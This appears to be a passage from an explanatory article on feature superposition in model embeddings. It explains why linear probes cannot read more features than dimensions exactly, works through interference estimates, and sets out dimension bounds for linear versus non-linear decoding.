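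With more features than dimensions, the equations can't all hold exactly. Suppose feature j adds the vector aⱼ to the embedding, and the probe vector bᵢ reads feature i. To read every feature exactly, we need bᵢ · aᵢ = 1 for every i and bᵢ · aⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j. For m features, these dot products form the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But the vectors have only d entries, so the matrix can have rank at most d. If m is greater than d, some features must interfere with the readings of others.

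The same argument applies to word categories. Park and colleagues showed that perfect steering requires all the words in a category to have exactly the same score. This is impossible when there are many more categories than dimensions, unless membership of some categories can be calculated by adding and subtracting membership of others.

The interference can still be small if few features are active at once. Suppose a model gives 100,000 features random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. The dot product of two of them typically has a size of about 1/64, or 0.016. If ten features are active with strength 1, the other nine typically change the reading of the tenth by √9 × 0.016 ≈ 0.05, because their effects partly cancel. With 1,000 active features, the error would be about 0.5, making it hard to tell whether a feature is present. An equation such as bᵢ · x = 1 can therefore hold approximately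 when few features are active, with the embeddings lying in a thin slab around the hyperplane it defines.

In February 2026, Garg and colleagues proved how many dimensions this requires in the worst case. If at most k of m features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, a number of dimensions proportional to

k² log m/ε²

is enough to read every feature linearly with an error below ε. For a fixed ε, they also proved that the number must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), so no cleverer arrangement of the vectors can do much better. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the requirement. Going from 10,000 features to 100 million only doubles it.

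The k² arises because the theorem covers the worst case. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest dot products are about 0.1, and nine of that size with the same sign would together change a reading by nearly 1. A model whose features rarely combine this way could work with fewer dimensions than the theorem requires.

Non-linear decoding needs far fewer dimensions. With a number proportional to k log(m/k), it can recover all the features exactly by finding the combination with the smallest total strength that could have produced the embedding. Replacing equations with thresholds, as Xiong does, helps much less. For features that are either present or absent, Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound as for equations, even if the probe only has to put each embedding on the correct side of a hyperplane.
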